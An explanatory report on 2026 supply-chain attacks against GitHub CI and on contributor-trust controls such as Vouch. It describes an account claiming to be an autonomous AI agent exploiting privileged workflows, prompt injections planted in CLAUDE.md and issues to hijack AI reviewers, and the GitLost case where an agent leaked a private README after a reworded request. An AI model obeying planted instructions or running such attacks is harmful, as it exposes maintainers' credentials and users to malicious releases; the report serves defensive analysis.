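Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, dates the account's activity from 21 February to 2 March and counts at least seven targeted repositories and at least twelve pull requests. Sharma works for StepSecurity, which sells protection for CI systems. Datadog, a monitoring company that was among the targets, used the account's activity log to count 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments across nine repositories between 27 February and 2 March (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, *When an AI agent came knocking*). The counts are compatible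 because Sharma's are minimums.

The account claimed to be an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, and it asked for cryptocurrency donations. It revised one attack six times in 18 hours, which is consistent with either an agent working alone or a person directing one.

### How a check gave strangers the project's permissions

GitHub offers an ordinary trigger for pull requests and a privileged one, pull_request_target. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that the two triggers treat pull requests from forks differently.

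| | Ordinary trigger | Privileged trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Whose workflow file runs | The pull request's | The main repository's |
| Whose code the job fetches by default | The pull request's | The main repository's |
| Whose permissions apply | An outsider's: a read-only token and no other secrets | The main repository's: its secrets, and a token that may be able to write |

Both defaults are fairly safe. The danger comes from running the outsider's code with the main repository's permissions, which a maintainer can do by accident. Suppose Ana wants the date library's workflow to test each outsider's pull request and post the results as a comment. The tests run under the ordinary trigger, but the read-only token can't post a comment. She switches to the privileged trigger, and now the job can comment but tests the main branch's code instead of the outsider's. So she adds a step that fetches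 the outsider's code, and everything seems to work. But any stranger can now open a pull request whose test code copies the job's token.

Ana can fix this by splitting the work between two workflows. One runs the outsider's code with a read-only token and no secrets. The other has permission to comment, never runs the outsider's code, and treats the first one's results as untrusted text. Fetching the code is harmless until something runs it, but GitHub warns that installing dependencies or loading a configuration file can run it.

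Hackerbot-claw found several versions of this fault. At awesome-go, a popular list of software written in Go, the quality check fetched and ran the contributor's own copy of the checking script. The attacker failed four times, succeeded twice and took a token with write access to the repository. At Akri, anybody could start a workflow for updating version numbers by leaving a comment, and that workflow ran a script from the pull request.

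Workflows at Microsoft, Datadog and RustPython inserted the name of a branch or file into a command, and the runner treated part of the name as instructions. A project can prevent this by passing such names to the command as plain data.

Sharma's totals for successful attacks range from four to six. The attacker's code ran at awesome-go, Akri, Datadog and the security scanner Trivy, and probably at Microsoft. At RustPython, the runner started to execute the planted text, but the attacker had encoded it wrongly. The attack on the ambient-code project failed.

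### Trivy: a stolen token and a lost repository

Trivy, made by Aqua Security, scans software for known vulnerabilities. One of its workflows used the privileged trigger and could reach a personal access token. This long-lived credential has its own permissions, so making the job's ordinary token read-only would not have limited it. *20 Days Later* (BoostSecurity) reports that at least 33 workflows across Aqua's projects used the personal access token, which apparently could write to several repositories.

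The attacker used the token to make Trivy's repository private, rename it and put an empty one in its place. The attacker also deleted years of releases and uploaded a suspicious file to a marketplace as part of Trivy's extension for code editors.

The attacker may not have got the token through hackerbot-claw's own pull request. Sharma traces the theft to that pull request, which ran on 28 February. But BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* describes a pull request from another account that ran secret-stealing code shortly after midnight on 27 February. It was open for only about a minute, long enough to start the workflow. According to a timeline by Trivy's lead maintainer, which the blogger Robert reproduces, somebody was misusing the token by 12:01 that day, about 15 hours before hackerbot-claw's pull request. The maintainer thinks the same attacker probably ran both accounts. Even so, the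 worst theft of the campaign is weak evidence of what an autonomous agent can do, because it's unclear whether an agent or a person carried it out.

### Datadog: older rules limited the damage

On 27 February, Datadog's workflow ran the attacker's first attempt 17 seconds after the pull request opened, and Datadog's AI reviewer raised an alert 16 seconds later. That attempt failed, but the alert did not prevent a second pull request from succeeding 18 minutes after the first. The attacker pushed a harmless commit to a new branch.

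Rules that Datadog already applied to all its repositories kept the attacker from doing much more. Changes to a main branch had to go through a pull request, and workflows could not create or approve pull requests. Datadog also restricted who could write to tags, the names that mark released versions. The vulnerable job had permission to write to the repository but no access to critical secrets.

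Datadog then allowed only members and owners to start the workflow, stopped inserting filenames into commands and set repository access to read-only in eight workflow files. Sharma says this took less than nine hours, though in Hamsen and colleagues' timeline the fix was merged eleven hours after the first pull request. These changes protect against future attacks, but Datadog fared better than Trivy in this one mainly because its workflow job had access to less.

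### ambient-code: an AI reviewer refused planted instructions

The ambient-code project used Claude Code to review pull requests. Any GitHub user could start the review workflow, which used the privileged trigger and fetched the outsider's files. One of those files was CLAUDE.md, which holds project instructions that Claude Code reads before it starts work. The attacker replaced those instructions with a prompt injection meant to make Claude Code alter the project's README, push the change and comment that the pull request was ready to merge.

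The reviewer, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognized the attack, refused to follow the attacker's instructions and posted a warning. It refused again in a second pull request, where the attacker had disguised the instructions as review guidelines.

The workflow's tool list limited the reviewer to reading pull requests, listing issues and posting comments. If the model had obeyed, it could not have changed the README, even though the job's token could write to the repository. It could still have posted the false approval as a comment, and only its refusal prevented that. Sharma overlooks the tool list and the rules that protected Datadog's main branch when concluding that Claude's detection was the only defence that held in the campaign.

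The refusals are weak evidence about AI reviewers in general, because an attacker can keep trying. Hamsen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of at least one successful injection against Claude Opus 4.6. The figure is 40.7% for Sonnet 4.5, and 58.4% after ten attempts for the smaller Haiku 4.5. If the ten attempts against Haiku were independent, each would succeed about 8% of the time, and the model would refuse two in a row about 84% of the time. Two refusals are therefore likely even from a weak model. Claude also refused instructions that hackerbot-claw planted in two of Datadog's bug reports, but those came from the same attacker. Newer models may resist better, but a project still has to decide what its reviewer could do if it were fooled.

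### Trivy's second compromise

Aqua disclosed the February attack on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but some of the old ones still worked, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). According to the vulnerability record in Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634*, the replacement took several days, so the attacker could have used an old credential to steal new ones. BoostSecurity thinks it is more likely that Aqua never replaced the original token.

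On 19 March, the attacker used an Aqua service account to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The attacker also tampered with two GitHub actions, which are reusable steps that projects include in their workflows. Projects often refer to an action by a version tag, and anyone with sufficient permission can move a tag to different code. The attacker moved 76 of the 77 tags on one action and all seven on the other. BoostSecurity counted more than 10,000 workflows that referred to the first action, and any that used a moved tag could run the malicious code without a change to their own files. The code stole credentials and then ran the normal scan, so the job appeared to succeed.

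Homebrew, a package manager for macOS and Linux, picked up the malicious release automatically. The release passed Homebrew's tests on six platforms because they checked only basic functionality. Homebrew then distributed it for more than three hours before somebody proposed reverting to the previous version.

Aqua says it contained the attack about three hours after it began, but the attacker returned on 22 March, published two more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. The malware was labelled as the work of TeamPCP, a known criminal group. Aqua considers this plausible but warns that the label could be false.

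Aqua has since begun to rely less on long-lived tokens. It advises users to refer to an action by its full commit hash, which nobody can redirect to other code. But a hash doesn't show that the code is trustworthy. The attacker's altered release workflow used a hash that pointed to a forged commit.

### prt-scan: hundreds of attempts, few successes

In March and April, another attacker tried to exploit the privileged trigger in hundreds of projects, in a campaign called prt-scan. *Six Accounts, One Actor*, by the security company Wiz, traces well over 500 pull requests, the first opened on 11 March, to six accounts. One account opened more than 475 of them in 26 hours. SafeDep's *prt-scan* counts at least 256 from that account on 3 April alone.

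Wiz infers that the attacker used AI from the speed of the campaign and from code tailored to each project's language and tools. The tailoring was often wrong, with some pull requests adding Rust build files to Python projects. Parts of the attack also needed permissions that the stolen tokens rarely had.

Wiz analysed more than 450 attempts, of which fewer than 10% succeeded. Most of the successes were against small hobby projects and exposed only short-lived GitHub credentials. But the attacker also stole some cloud credentials and compromised at least two npm packages, across 106 versions. Even a low success rate is a concern when attempts take so little effort, since 5% of 450 would be more than 20 projects.

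Sentry, OpenSearch, NixOS and other large projects blocked the attack. According to Wiz, their defences included requiring approval for first-time contributors, limiting who could start a workflow, and running it only when certain files changed. Requiring approval for newcomers is a simple reputation check that works against an attacker whose account opened its first malicious pull request two minutes after signing up. It would be less effective against one who had first contributed a useful spelling correction.

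### What GitHub has changed

Since 8 December 2025, GitHub has always taken the workflow file for the privileged trigger from the repository's default branch, according to its *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025). An attacker can no longer pick an old branch that still has a vulnerable workflow, but the change doesn't protect a project if the workflow on its default branch is vulnerable.

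On 18 June 2026, GitHub (2026) changed the standard step that workflows use to fetch code. In privileged workflows, the step now refuses the most common ways of fetching an outsider's pull request unless the project opts out. GitHub scheduled the same protection to reach older supported versions in July, but projects that refer to the step by a commit's fingerprint have to upgrade it themselves, because the fingerprint blocks security fixes as well as malicious updates.

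The same day, GitHub (2026) described policies that let an organization restrict which events and people can start workflows in all its repositories, so that one faulty workflow file is less dangerous. By default, workflows triggered by pull_request_target can no longer write to the main branch's build cache, which makes it harder to pass malicious files to a more trusted job. GitHub also now holds workflow runs that look suspicious until someone responsible for the repository approves them, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*.

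The broadest change is to block pull_request_target by default in public repositories. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) moved the start from 2 November to 2 December and scheduled two trial blocks of two hours each. Projects that need the trigger can allow it for particular workflows, and existing policies on triggers stay in force. The default should help most with old workflows that nobody has looked at in years. It can't protect a project that depends on a faulty workflow and therefore allows it.

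The new fetching step would probably have stopped the February attacks on awesome-go, Trivy and ambient-code's review workflow, and the default block would have stopped them unless the projects had allowed the trigger. Neither covers workflows that start from a comment, which hackerbot-claw used to get in at Akri, Microsoft and Datadog. Projects have to protect those workflows themselves. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), an advisory from the Open Source Security Foundation, recommends letting only trusted collaborators start such workflows, making tokens read-only by default, and keeping the workflows that test outsiders' code separate from those that publish releases.

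## Agents that run inside the build system: Cline and GitHub Agentic Workflows

Many projects now start a coding agent inside CI whenever somebody opens an issue or comments on one, mainly to save maintainers' time. GitHub (2026) quotes an executive at the retailer Marks & Spencer, who says the retailer's developers were losing hours every sprint (a planning period of a few weeks) to sorting issues, maintaining dependencies and reviewing routine changes.

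Some projects connect several agents. In the main repository for .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, one agent investigates CI failures every 12 hours and files issues about them, according to *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026). A second agent reads those issues and proposes repairs as draft pull requests. Once a day, a third assesses the work of both and suggests changes to their instructions. People review those changes before merging them.

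An agent in CI can combine text from strangers, a model that may act on it, and credentials, which are safer kept apart. Without credentials, a model that reads a malicious bug report can do little more than give a bad answer, and a stranger has no easy way to mislead a model that reads only the maintainers' text. But an agent that sorts issues has to read what strangers write, and the job that runs it usually has a token. *GitInject* (2026) applies Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" to a closely related combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out.

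### How prompt injection works

A model receives its instructions and its material as one stream of text. When Ana's agent sorts a bug report for the date library, that stream contains Ana's instructions, the report and the output of any commands the agent has run. The harness can mark where the report begins and ends, but the marks don't stop the model from following a request inside the report. A stranger could describe a real problem with British dates and then, in the tone of a maintainer, tell the agent to include private settings in its reply. The model may treat this as part of its task and comply.

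SQL injection was a similar fault in web applications. A site built a database command by joining its own text to a visitor's, so the visitor could write part of the command. Programmers fixed it by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) argues that agents can't use the same fix, because users mean their text to be instructions. When a stranger asks for the date library to read 03/04/2026 as 3 April, the agent is supposed to consider acting on the request, so it has to judge whether the request is legitimate and can judge wrongly.

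Training models to refuse suspicious requests and filtering text before the model sees it both help, but neither is reliable. The ambient-code project's AI reviewer refused hackerbot-claw's instructions twice, but Claude Opus 4.5 obeyed planted instructions in every test that the security researcher Adnan Khan reports in *Clinejection*. Maintainers have more control over what an agent can do than over whether it obeys such instructions.

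### Cline: from an issue-sorting agent to an unauthorized release

Khan ran those tests on a copy of a workflow from Cline, an open-source coding agent that runs in code editors or on the command line. Cline's maintainers had set up Claude Code to read and respond to each new issue. Any GitHub user could start the workflow by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident, Rizwan (2026) compares this to giving every GitHub user a shell on the runner.

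The issue-sorting workflow's token could only read the repository and write to issues, but its job shared a build cache with the nightly release workflow, which held Cline's publishing credentials. An attacker who controlled the issue-sorting agent could use the cache to reach the release job.

The nightly credentials could also be used to publish production releases, because Cline used one npm package for both and the two marketplaces for its editor extension issued credentials per publisher rather than per extension. Cline's workflow required a maintainer to approve production releases, but a thief with a nightly token could skip that workflow and publish straight to the registry.

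| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the issue-sorting agent. |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the vulnerability privately. He tries three more times by 7 February. |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release jobs fail in a way that suggests somebody has tampered with the cache. |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings. Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes and starts replacing credentials. |
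| 10 February | An anonymous person tells Khan that they have working npm and OpenVSX credentials. Khan passes this on to Cline. |
| 11 February | Cline replies that it has revoked all the old credentials. |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Somebody uses the old npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. |
| 17 February, 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0. It also revokes the token and marks 2.3.0 as deprecated. |

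Cline had deleted the wrong npm token on 9 February. It checked npm's management page for the organization, which showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed one.

The unauthorized version was current for about eight hours. Its only change was to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source project, on the user's machine. An attacker could have used the same token to deliver malware. Neither Rizwan nor Khan gives a download count, though The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations. The editor extension, which had passed 5 million installs, was unaffected because Cline had replaced its marketplace credentials correctly.

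The thief may have come in through the agent, but that isn't certain. Khan calls it the most obvious route but couldn't confirm it, and Rizwan explains how the theft was possible but presents no direct evidence of how it happened.

Cline has removed the issue-sorting agent and says any future automation will be read-only and have no shell. Workflows that hold publishing credentials no longer use the cache, which closes the route between the two jobs. Cline also moved npm releases to trusted publishing, which leaves no long-lived token to overlook when replacing credentials. Each version from 2.4.0 onwards has an attestation that links it to a commit and a workflow run, which would help users notice a release made elsewhere with a stolen token. When Cline replaces a credential, it now tests that the old one has stopped working.

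Khan also recommended publishing nightly versions as a separate package with its own credentials, so that anyone who stole those credentials could damage only the nightly version.

### How GitHub Agentic Workflows separates reading from writing

GitHub Agentic Workflows is an open-source tool for running agents in CI. GitHub released a public preview in June 2026 and made it generally available on 28 October (Rojas, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, 2026). Its designers assumed that an agent would try to read and change things it shouldn't, so they tried to limit the harm a misled agent could do (GitHub, *Under the hood*, 2026).

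A maintainer writes a text file whose header specifies what starts the workflow, which tools and websites the agent can use, and which outputs it can produce. The rest of the file describes the task in ordinary language. A compiler converts the file into a standard GitHub workflow, ties its actions to exact commits, and rejects settings that break the compiler's rules. In strict mode, which is the default, those rules forbid giving the agent write permissions.

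Compiling keeps the agent's permissions separate from its instructions. If Ana asks the agent in her task description to open a pull request but her header allows only comments and labels, the compiled workflow has no job that could open one, and text in a stranger's bug report can't add one.

Suppose Ana allows one comment and up to three labels per run. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes what happens when a bug report arrives:

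1. The workflow checks whether the person who triggered it has a suitable role. It then cleans the report by disabling mentions of other users, converting HTML tags, removing links to sites that aren't on an approved list and shortening very long text.
2. The agent reads the report in a container with read-only permissions and a firewall. It has no direct access to secrets. Even the key for the AI provider stays in a separate proxy, which forwards the agent's requests to the model.
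3. The agent saves its proposed comment and labels to a file and stops. Nothing has changed on GitHub yet.
4. A second AI agent, which can't write to the repository either, examines the file for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations. By default, the workflow ends here if it finds a threat.
5. Ordinary software checks the type and number of outputs and removes secrets and unwanted links. Separate jobs then post the comment and add the labels, each with only the permissions it needs.

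Pull requests from forks don't start these workflows unless a project allows it, according to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*.

This design would have made an attack like the one on Cline much harder. A misled agent could still run commands, but it would find no publishing credentials and could contact only approved sites. Cline's agent didn't have the publishing token either, so a project using this design should still keep its release jobs from reading caches that less trusted jobs can write to.

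Isolation also makes the agent less useful, because coding tasks need compilers and other tools from the runner. As a compromise, GitHub lets the agent read most of the runner's files but hides selected folders.

### Harm through permitted outputs

The final checks cover whether Ana's agent is allowed to comment, but not whether the comment is true. A stranger might persuade the agent to call a serious security bug harmless and label the report as a duplicate, and the checks would permit both. The second AI agent might object, but the same trick may work on it because it uses the same AI engine by default and reads text that the stranger has influenced.

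Limits on the number of outputs are better at preventing spam. If a workflow can open at most three pull requests per run, a misled agent can't overwhelm the maintainers with hundreds at once. A malicious pull request still has to pass the project's checks and review, but a false comment can mislead people as soon as it appears.

A permitted comment can leak information too. In July 2026 the security company Noma demonstrated an attack called GitLost on its own repositories, according to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026). Noma's workflow could read the organization's private repositories and comment on public issues. The researchers wrote a public issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive, and the agent replied with the contents of a private repository's README file. The agent had refused the request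 until the researchers reworded it to look like a continuation of its existing task.

In GitLost, the agent stayed within its permissions, both in the files it read and in the output it produced. A filter that looks for passwords and tokens is unlikely to remove a private README. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* reports that Noma recommends giving agents as little access as possible and restricting what they can post publicly. If the agent had been able to read only the public repository, it would have had no private file to leak, even if it misjudged the request.

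Maintainers can also weaken the design by granting direct write permissions or adding custom jobs. Its protections cover neither, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026). A KubeStellar workflow that Khelifi and colleagues use as an example limits its agent to three labels, but its header also requests write permission for issues, the kind of direct access that strict mode is meant to reject.

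### Which safeguards projects declare

*GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) searched 196,938 active repositories with at least 300 commits to find out how projects run agents in CI. It found 15,928 workflow files in 6,345 repositories that had used or configured a coding agent at some point. Such workflows appeared in 7.9% of repositories less than a year old, compared with 2.6% of older ones.

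In the latest versions, 38.4% of the workflows appeared to review changes, 34.4% to sort issues, and only 5.7% to write code. Among workflows that start from an issue or comment, 85% restrict who can trigger them, but only 19% explicitly set the token's permissions. Leaving the permissions unset isn't necessarily dangerous, because a repository's defaults may already be read-only. The privileged trigger is more worrying, because only 55% of the 327 agent workflows that used it restricted who could start them.

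Restricting who can start an agent doesn't control whose text it reads. When Ana assigns a bug report to Copilot, for example, the agent reads text that someone else may have written. GitLost's workflow also ran when somebody assigned an issue to it.

Many projects later remove their agents. Ogenrwot and colleagues estimate that 10% of repositories lose all their detected agent workflows within a month, 20% within three months and 44% within a year. Another 174 repositories removed theirs on the day they added them. These figures don't show that maintainers found the agents unsafe or useless, because a project that moves its agent to a shared workflow in another repository appears to have removed it, and a single decision sometimes covered many repositories. The software company Pulumi, for example, removed Copilot setup files from 33 repositories together.

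Khelifi and colleagues examined the instructions in 1,248 source files for GitHub Agentic Workflows. They labelled a sample of 294 files by hand and found that only 9.4% explicitly addressed prompt injection. A warning to the agent may help, but it relies on the same judgement that the attacker is trying to mislead, so a missing warning matters less than a missing limit on permissions. The sample doesn't show how common such limits are, because the researchers labelled only the instructions, not the headers.

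Projects also keep agent configuration outside their workflows, in files that list the tools a harness loads and the commands it can run without asking for permission. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,660 public repositories that combined at least two kinds of agent configuration. Of these, 409 (15.4%) either did not pin the version of a tool package or approved a broad range of commands in advance.

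Open versions were the most common problem, affecting 260 repositories. They let the harness install a newer release than the one the maintainers examined, which is risky if an attacker has taken over the package. Broad approval removes a chance for the user to stop a misled agent before it runs a command.

The rate across GitHub may differ, because Kapner and colleagues looked for repositories that advertise or distribute agent tools. They also examined only the files, so they don't know whether anyone used the risky settings or whether other restrictions applied. Their scanner and a separate program they wrote to check it both misread one of Claude Code's permission rules, and correcting the mistake removed 62 findings.

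## Vouch: admitting contributors by personal recommendation

Restricting what a workflow can do protects a project's credentials, but maintainers still have to deal with every pull request. In February 2026 Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a tool that can automatically close pull requests from anyone a project hasn't approved. Hashimoto founded the software company HashiCorp and later started Ghostty, an open-source terminal.

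### The effort that used to filter contributions

In the documentation for Vouch, Hashimoto argues that the effort required to contribute kept out many careless changes for more than 20 years. People had to understand a project's code, write a change and submit it, which deterred many who lacked the skill. With AI, someone who understands almost none of the code can submit a plausible change. Because a submission is no longer a sign of effort, Hashimoto concludes that projects should decide explicitly whom they trust.

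Other maintainers describe a similar problem. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studied the AI rules of 67 prominent open-source projects and found that maintainers complained most consistently about the burden of review. Metasploit, for example, had received neatly formatted AI-assisted changes that didn't do what their descriptions claimed.

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests that maintainers had labelled or retitled as "slop", a common word for low-value AI output. It found 1,786 in 76 repositories. The monthly number rose from five or fewer in early 2025 to 342 in May 2026. Some of that rise may only reflect wider use of the word, and the count leaves out bad pull requests that maintainers closed without calling them slop.

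The old filter also kept out good contributors. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* agrees with Hashimoto about effort but adds that the older process of mailing lists and carefully formatted patches was a high barrier that many projects worked hard to lower.

A vouch only partly replaces that effort. Someone submitting ten changes used to do the work ten times, but a maintainer vouches for an account only once, and that covers everything the account submits.

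### How the list works

Suppose Ana and Ben adopt Vouch for the date library. Their repository now holds a text file with one account name per line. A minus sign before a name marks an account the project has denounced, and a maintainer can add the reason. Anyone with write access can vouch for or denounce an account by commenting on an issue or discussion, and Vouch edits the file and commits the change. A later version added a separate list of people who may vouch, according to a post from Hashimoto's account, mitchellh. Ana could use it to let an experienced user vouch for others without giving that user write access.

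When somebody opens a pull request, Vouch looks up the author. Bots, people with write access and vouched contributors pass automatically. Vouch can close everybody else's pull requests, or only those from denounced accounts. If an agent works through a person's account, as Claude Code does, Vouch checks that person's status.

Ghostty uses the strict setting. A newcomer has to open a discussion that briefly explains what they want to change and why, in their own words and without AI. If a maintainer approves, the newcomer can submit pull requests from then on. People who contributed before Vouch existed have to apply too. Ghostty denounces people who repeatedly break its rules or submit poor work, and bots then close everything they post to the project. Contributors may use AI to write code if they can explain the result without its help.

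A project that only denounced offenders would miss most of the 1,786 pull requests that Raskin and colleagues found. They came from 1,074 accounts, at least half of which submitted only one of them. Even if all the projects had shared one list and blocked each account after its first flagged pull request, they would have stopped at most 712, or 40%.

Vouch is a poor defence against attacks on CI, because it acts only after a pull request has opened, when other workflows may already be running. The attack on Trivy needed no more than a minute. Vouch's own check uses the privileged trigger, but it has no reason to run the pull request author's code, because it needs only the author's name. GitHub scheduled a default block on that trigger for December, and projects may have to exempt Vouch's check from it.

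### Trusting another project's list

Vouch can also read the lists of other projects, so someone trusted by one project is automatically welcome in another. Hashimoto hopes that projects with shared values will build a web of trust this way.

Suppose the date library's maintainers trust the list of a calendar app, whose maintainers vouch for anyone who introduces themselves. Carl introduces himself and they add him. He then uses a coding agent to open six pull requests on the date library without reading them. Vouch finds his name on the calendar app's list and leaves all six open, even though nobody at the date library decided to trust Carl and the calendar app's maintainers haven't seen the changes.

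Ana and Ben can still reject Carl's changes, so the main harm is wasted time. The harm is greater if they review his changes less carefully because somebody vouched for him. They can denounce Carl, provided their own entries take priority over imported ones, or they can stop using the calendar app's list. But if they import ten lists, the next careless contributor needs to satisfy only the most lenient of those projects.

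Importing denouncements has the opposite problem, because the harshest project can exclude people from all the others. A maintainer might denounce somebody over a personal quarrel, and every project that imports the list would block that person too. Ghostty publishes its denouncements partly so that other projects can use them. Ana can check whether a denouncement has a stated reason before relying on it, but Vouch doesn't require maintainers to give one.

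Vouch lists are easier to abuse when they are combined automatically. In *Show HN*, rosslazer presented an index that collects public Vouch lists and gives more weight to vouches from repositories with many stars (users' bookmarks). The plan was to let projects use it to approve contributors. A commenter pointed out that somebody could create repositories just to raise their own score. This wouldn't work against Ana and Ben if they choose by hand which lists to trust.

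### Ghostty and other projects since February

Vouch attracted attention quickly, gaining 3,024 stars within eleven days of the repository's creation, according to Ecosyste.ms. There is much less evidence that projects use it. When rosslazer's program searched GitHub for Vouch lists, it found few.

*Open Source Stewardship Communities* (Robles and German, 2026) examines AI rules from 209 projects and describes five projects that restrict outside code although their maintainers use AI. Ghostty is the only one of the five that uses vouches, and its rule was still in force on 3 September. OpenAI's Codex accepts code by invitation only, and the web browser Ladybird no longer accepts public pull requests.

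We can get a rough idea of what happened to contributions from the figures in Ghostty's release notes for versions 1.2.0 (Ghostty, 2025), 1.3.0 (Ghostty, 2026) and 1.4.0 (Ghostty, 2026), the latest major version.

| Version | Released | Months of work | Contributors | Commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2.0 | September 2025 | 6 | 149 | 2,676 |
| 1.3.0 | March 2026 | 6 | 180 | 2,858 |
| 1.4.0 | October 2026 | 7 | 172 | 2,889 |

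Vouch appeared about a month before version 1.3.0, so 1.4.0 is the first major version of Ghostty developed mostly under the new rule. Contributions clearly didn't collapse. The number of contributors fell slightly despite the extra month, which might be due to Vouch or chance. The totals don't separate newcomers from regular contributors or count the people who gave up when they saw that they had to apply. They also don't show whether maintainers now spend less time on bad pull requests, which was the purpose of the rule.

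Ghostty also plans to leave GitHub. Hashimoto (2026), in *Ghostty Is Leaving GitHub*, blames outages that interrupted work almost every day. The project can take its list along, because Vouch's file format works on any code-hosting site, but it will need to replace the automation that runs on GitHub.

### GitHub's limits on who may open pull requests

GitHub added its own controls in 2026. On 13 February, it announced that projects could turn off pull requests or let only people with write access open them (*New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). In June, it introduced a cap on how many pull requests someone without write access can have open at once in a repository (*Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). Since August, administrators have been able to set the cap for a whole organization (*Set pull request limits at the organization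 level*, 2026).

| Control | What a newcomer can do | How a project admits an outsider it trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests off | Copy the code, but not propose changes through pull requests | It can't |
| Collaborators only | Read and comment on pull requests, but not open them | Gives them write access |
| Cap on open pull requests | Open pull requests up to the cap | Adds them to a bypass list |
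| Vouch, with Ghostty's rules | Ask for a vouch | Adds them to the vouched list |

The collaborators-only setting requires a project to give people more power than they need. If Ana wants to accept one fix from a stranger, she has to grant write access, which would also let the stranger give Copilot tasks and approve its workflow runs. With Vouch, she can allow the stranger only to propose changes.

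The cap is the least restrictive of these controls, because a newcomer can still submit a fix without asking anyone. GitHub introduced it when developers were merging more than 90 million pull requests a month, up from about 25 million in January 2023. In GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, a maintainer of AutoGPT reports that the cap has made the team want to review pull requests again. A maintainer of Homebrew welcomes it because enthusiastic users had been submitting many nearly identical changes.

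A cap helps less when the bad pull requests come from many people who each send one, as often happened in Raskin and colleagues' data. It also can't stop someone who opens one pull request in each of several hundred projects, and GitHub is looking for ways to detect this. GitHub plans to exempt people from the cap automatically if, for example, they have an old account or an earlier merge in the project. These criteria are a simple version of the scores that tools such as Good Egg compute.

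### The cost to newcomers

The developer who wants to fix British dates knows nobody at the date library. If the library used Ghostty's rules, the developer wouldn't need a contact there, but would have to write a convincing request and wait for a maintainer to read it. Even Ghostty, with millions of daily users, has only about a dozen core maintainers (Hashimoto, *Superlogical*, 2026). If the library accepted pull requests only from collaborators, the developer could report the bug but not submit the fix. In June, GitHub added another setting that lets only collaborators open issues, which would stop the developer from reporting the bug too. Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026) notes that a bug report may be a newcomer's first useful contribution.

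Requiring a vouch also removes much of the evidence that reviewers find useful. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, reviewers said newcomers with AI-assisted changes earn credibility mainly through what they do during the review, such as keeping the change small, showing test results and responding to comments. A newcomer asking Ghostty for a vouch can explain the change but has had no chance to do most of these things.

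Robles and German worry about long-term effects, though their predictions will take years to test. People tend to favour those who resemble them, so admitting contributors by recommendation may narrow the group. Maintainers usually start as contributors, and a few maintainers with good agents can keep a project active for years while nobody learns to replace them.

When GitHub released its February settings, one commenter called them "anti-OSS" (against open-source software) and said GitHub should instead detect agents' pull requests and let projects block those. Detection would miss agents that work through a person's account and leave no trace. GitHub accepts that restrictions can affect well-meaning first-time contributors the most, but says projects don't have to use them.

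Hashimoto also leaves the decision to each project. "I'm not the value police for the world," he wrote in the announcement quoted in *Vouch* (Willison, 2026). In an earlier AI policy, Ghostty promised to help junior developers who worked without AI and made a real effort to learn.

A project can fairly tell anyone who thinks they are owed a review that it sets its own rules for contributors. As Robles and German point out, an open-source licence lets people change and share the code but doesn't oblige maintainers to consider their changes. This answers the general concern about newcomers less well, because if most well-known projects separately require a recommendation, beginners will have few places to earn one. Shared lists also make these decisions less local, since one project's decision can then exclude somebody from many others.

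Many projects may not need such a strict rule. Half of the affected repositories in Raskin and colleagues' data had fewer than five flagged pull requests in two years. Even if the true number is several times higher, closing these pull requests by hand is probably less work than handling an application from every newcomer.

### Agents and thieves behind a trusted account

A vouch covers an account and is no evidence that any particular change is correct or safe. Suppose Ben vouches for Dana, whose first few fixes are excellent. Six months later she tells an agent to work through every open bug and submits the results unread. Vouch lets them all through because they come from the same account. Ben can withdraw the vouch once he notices the decline, but that may take a while because he expects good work from her. GitHub's cap would help, since an agent's pull requests count towards the limit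 of the person using it. With a cap of three, Dana could have only three unread changes waiting at a time.

Anyone who steals Dana's account also gets her vouch, at the date library and at every project that imports its list. The thief still can't merge anything, so the library's required checks and reviews matter as much as they did before Ben vouched for Dana.

Stealing Ben's account would be more useful to a thief, because his write access would let the thief vouch for new accounts. Those accounts would stay on the list after Ben recovered his own. Vouch records every change to the list as a commit, so Ana could use the history to find and remove the names the thief added. She could also set Vouch to propose additions as pull requests, which need approval under the repository's rules. One required approval might not be enough, because the pull request's recorded author would probably be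 a bot, so the thief could approve it from Ben's account.

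## Good Egg: scoring contributors by their merge history

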